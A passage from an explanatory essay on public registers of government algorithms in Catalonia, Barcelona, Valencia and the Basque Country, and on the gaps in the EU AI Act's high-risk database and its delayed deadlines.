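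Suppose her neighbour has also consented and qualifies, but the program overlooks him and he gets no letter. Under the law, offering a service does not in itself open an administrative procedure, so he may also have no refusal to appeal. He would need a public description of how the program picks people even to suspect a mistake. The law requires the government to report to parliament every year on waiting times, appointments and complaints, but the required indicators do not cover automated services.

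*El dret d'accés a la informació pública, la protecció de dades*, an article in a Generalitat library, argues that the Generalitat has wide powers to regulate its own use of algorithms and that some reforms are still needed. A duty to keep the register would be a small reform. Serra (2026), in *Catalonia to Launch AI Registry for Labour Impact*, reported that in September 2026 the government was instead planning a different register, along with an observatory, to track the effects of AI on jobs and workers' rights.

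### AOC's transparency sheets

AOC was publishing descriptions of its own systems before the Generalitat's register existed. It wanted users to understand how and why a system had reached a decision, and reviewers to be able to find errors and unintended biases. While preparing its template, it studied the first city registers, those of Amsterdam and Helsinki, and Barcelona's January 2023 model for a municipal register. It also studied a standard from Eurocities, a network of European cities. That standard drew on a British one.

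One sheet, AOC's *Transparència algorithmic*, covers the chatbots that answer questions about AOC's services. It first describes the problems they are meant to solve: AOC's help centre was handling more than 91,000 requests a year, staff couldn't be available around the clock, and many users had trouble finding information.

A chatbot can cause harm even though it makes no decisions about anyone. One of these bots explains e-NOTUM, the service through which administrations send official notices. Under Spanish law, if someone is required to receive notices electronically, or has chosen to, a notice left unopened for ten days counts as rejected and the procedure continues. If the bot told a man he had a month to open a notice, he could lose the chance to contest a fine. The number of requests explains why AOC wanted a bot, but judging the risk requires knowing how often its answers are wrong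 and who checks them.

Another AOC entry describes a program with much more direct consequences. In Catalonia, an energy company must ask municipal social services whether a household is vulnerable before cutting it off for non-payment. AOC's program produces the vulnerability report by combining data from other administrations with the council's own social records. The program contains no AI, but AOC described it because the case is sensitive and affects vulnerable people.

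A made-up household shows why that was right. A woman lives alone on an income slightly above the limit for one person. Her daughter and baby grandson move in, which raises the limit, but the municipal records still list one resident. The program copies the data accurately and applies the rule correctly, but its report is wrong. A register entry that named the records the program uses would give the family, or a social worker, a good idea of where to look for the error.

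AOC says that the Generalitat's format is more concise than its own sheets, and that the register also serves as an inventory of technology for the administration. Short entries are easier to write and keep current, but they may leave out details such as which records a program uses. Officials who need the inventory for their own work have a reason to correct it, which may help keep it up to date. Because most Catalan administrations use AOC's services, a good entry on one of them can be useful to residents of many towns.

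### Twelve systems, counted from outside

On 29 February 2024, two days after the government's agreement, the digital innovation project of Taula d'entitats del Tercer Sector Social, a federation of Catalan social organisations, presented its own map of public algorithms, *Radar de algoritmos de inteligencia artificial y procesos de decisión automatizada* (2024). The federation wanted to help social organisations form a shared position and to map the AI and automated decision systems already in use that affect access to social rights. Working with KSNET, it identified 12 systems that Catalan administrations were using or developing, three of which belonged to AOC.

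So at least a quarter of the systems had an owner that already published descriptions. It is harder to say how many of the other nine are in an official list today. The register's total of 31 entries can't show this, because the federation included systems still under development, while the register is limited to the Generalitat and its public sector. If the nine belong to the Generalitat and are in use, all of them should be in the register, but if they belong to town councils, the register could be complete and still include none of them. Comparing the two lists name by name would take an afternoon and would be the best available test of the register.

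Other organisations outside government published on related subjects in 2024. The Institut de Drets Humans de Catalunya's *Qui hi ha darrere de la intel·ligència artificial a Catalunya?* discusses diversity as a way to reduce discriminatory bias in Catalan AI. Lafede.cat's *Algoritmes i intel·ligència artificial al sector públic*, a guide to automated decisions, puts the questions of what to automate and why before technical ones. This is similar to Peiró's wish to involve citizens while a system is still an idea.

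### Barcelona's protocol and its unfinished register

Barcelona has the most elaborate rules of any administration discussed here, but it has produced fewer visible results than the Generalitat. The city council adopted a strategy on algorithms in April 2021. In 2022 it adopted a protocol for introducing them and published it in the municipal gazette on 23 December (Ajuntament de Barcelona, 2022).

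The protocol covers a system from the first request to its removal. A department that wanted software to rank requests for home help, for example, would fill in an application form. The city would assign the system one of several risk levels, taken from the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, and the safeguards would depend on that level. These begin with the public tender, because the city can still demand information from a supplier at that stage. The protocol provides for a sheet describing the system, a report on its likely impact and an entry in a register of algorithms. Later stages include audits and, when the city stops using the system, the destruction of its data, which protects privacy but makes old decisions harder to reconstruct.

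The city has been slower with the register itself. Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Estratègia per a l'adopció ètica, democràtica i sostenible de la intel·ligència artificial* (2026), its plan for 2026 to 2028, still lists the Public Register of Algorithms as unfinished. The city has to update the register's design to cover each system's capabilities and limits, and then publish the contents on the municipal transparency website. It is unclear whether residents can consult a working register in December 2026.

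As planned, the register would be better than those of Amsterdam and Helsinki were in 2020. Besides the purpose, data and risks of each system, the city intends to publish impact studies by its advisory council on AI, audit reports and a final assessment. An audit report could show an error like BOSCO's if the auditors tested the program against the law. But the city acknowledges that it buys a significant share of its AI from companies and research centres. It plans standard contract clauses on transparency, without which it might not have the information to publish.

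For now, the strategy is the closest thing to an official list. It mentions software robots that process licence applications, a pilot in which generative AI helps to draft financial control reports on contracts, and chatbots on the web pages for social benefits. It also includes the two systems that Peiró wrote about, MARIO and the social services tool. The city's information on these two has hardly changed. The success rate for MARIO is "above 85%", the same figure that municipal sources gave for her article in Barcelona Metròpolis a few years earlier. The city says it trained the social services tool on 200,000 interviews, whereas Peiró reported 300,000 in 2020. Both numbers could be right if the city discarded some records. A dated entry with a history of changes would show why they differ.

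The city also says it uses the social services tool to compare the program's suggestions with its professionals' decisions. It therefore has, or could easily produce, a figure for how often professionals disagree with the program, which was missing for RisCanvi. The strategy doesn't give this figure, and its description of the tool doesn't mention the bias audit that, according to Peiró, the city had commissioned by 2020.

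There are no known comments by Peiró on the protocol, the 2026 strategy or the Generalitat's register, and no document shows that she influenced any of them. Her article after July 2022 discussed the Urban Artificial Intelligence Atlas, which the city counts among the results of its 2021 strategy. Her seat on the city's advisory council on transparency isn't evidence that the city followed her advice.

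In the strategy, the city says it wants to forbid its staff to use any AI system that it hasn't approved and entered in an internal register of applications. This rule might do more for completeness than any of the transparency measures, because staff couldn't use a system that was left out. Barcelona could apply the same rule to the public register, so that no department except the police could start using a system before residents could read about it.

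Smaller councils have begun to follow. In June 2023 the provincial council, Diputació de Barcelona (2023), offered them a practical guide based on the city's experience. The AI policy of Ajuntament de Mataró, the council of a city up the coast, has a section on a municipal register of algorithms, but that section is not itself a list that people can read.

### A legal duty in Valencia, a catalogue in the Basque Country

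Cotino Hueso (2023), in *Transparencia de la inteligencia artificial pública*, points out that Spain's national transparency law of 2013 has no specific rule on algorithms. He considers the Valencian transparency law of 2022 an important advance. It requires the administration to proactively publish information about algorithmic and AI systems that affect administrative procedures or public services, including an understandable explanation of how each system is designed and works, its level of risk and a contact point. A report from the Universitat de València notes that the law covers automated systems as well as AI, so the Valencian equivalent of BOSCO should be on the list.

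This is very nearly the legal duty that the first city registers lacked. But in December 2023, more than a year after the law, the Valencian government's director general of transparency, José Tárrega, was still only announcing a register in an interview with AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación. Diari València's *Generalitat promotes responsible AI use to improve public services* (2026) reports that the government's head of information technology spoke in favour of ethics and transparency in AI at the opening of a computing event in 2026. It is unclear whether the register has opened. Valencia therefore went for some time without the register its law required, while Catalonia has a register but no comparable legal duty to keep one. The Catalan arrangement is more useful to a resident with a question today, but it is also easier to abandon.

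Even a poor register can be useful if someone reads it sceptically. The Basque Government's catalogue omits the police's risk-scoring systems, but El Salto went through its 17 entries in November 2026 and found that eight of the systems use Microsoft or OpenAI technology. Lanbide, the Basque employment service, profiles jobseekers. The housing department groups applicants for subsidised homes by age, sex and income, with no measures against discrimination. Peiró had to ask some thirty specialists for examples in 2020, whereas El Salto could start from the administration's own account and concentrate on what was wrong with it.

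### Proposals for a national register

La Marea argued for compulsory registration in March 2025. Besides secrecy, the magazine complained that nobody had plans to update obsolete and biased algorithms that influence court decisions. A register could help with that if entries gave the date of the last revision, since an old date is easy to notice and hard to justify. Cotino Hueso's *Guía práctica ¿Cómo abrir los algoritmos públicos?* (2024) had already taken a similar position on scope, calling for transparency in all kinds of automated systems and more of it where the risk is higher.

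No compulsory national register seems to have followed. One bill would instead have reinforced the secrecy of the tax authority's algorithms, but it lapsed because of the general election, according to El Derecho's *El [mal] uso de los algoritmos por la Administración tributaria* (2026). Tax inspectors have a better case for secrecy than the ministry had over BOSCO. If the tax authority revealed that a program flagged every business whose expenses exceeded 40% of its income, some businesses would declare 39%. That is a reason to withhold the threshold, but not to hide the program's existence.

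The government's latest step is the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), dated November. The guide covers administrations' duties under the AI Act and how to buy AI, but has no chapter on a national register. Its first principle is that AI assists officials and people always make the final decision. BOSCO doesn't follow that principle, but it runs on fixed rules, so guidance about AI may not apply to it.

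### What the European database will leave out

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, has the same gap. The Act creates a database of high-risk AI systems, most of it open to the public. The developer of such a system must register it, and a public authority that uses it must add its own entry. That entry links to the developer's and summarises the authority's assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits, selecting job applicants, admitting students and helping judges to apply the law.

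This will cover some of the systems that matter most to Peiró's argument, possibly including Galicia's program for matching unemployed people with jobs. Barcelona's social services tool is less certain to be covered, because the city could argue that it only suggests forms of help and doesn't determine who is eligible. BOSCO probably won't be covered, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to include software that only follows rules written by people.

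Probably none of AOC's three entries in the Generalitat's register would appear in the European database. The energy poverty program isn't AI. The chatbots have to make clear that users are talking to a machine, but answering questions about online services isn't a high-risk use. The third system checks by video that people applying for a digital identity are who they claim to be, and the AI Act excludes this kind of check from its high-risk category.

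The Act classes software that estimates the risk of reoffending as high-risk when law enforcement authorities use it, and it counts bodies that carry out criminal sentences among those authorities. If RisCanvi meets the definition of AI, the Catalan prison service will have to register it, but in a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open, so a prisoner's lawyer would learn more from Peiró's 2020 inventory.

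Nobody has to make these entries yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply to such uses from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in service comply. A tool that a city has been using since before Peiró's first inventory could therefore be among the last to be entered.
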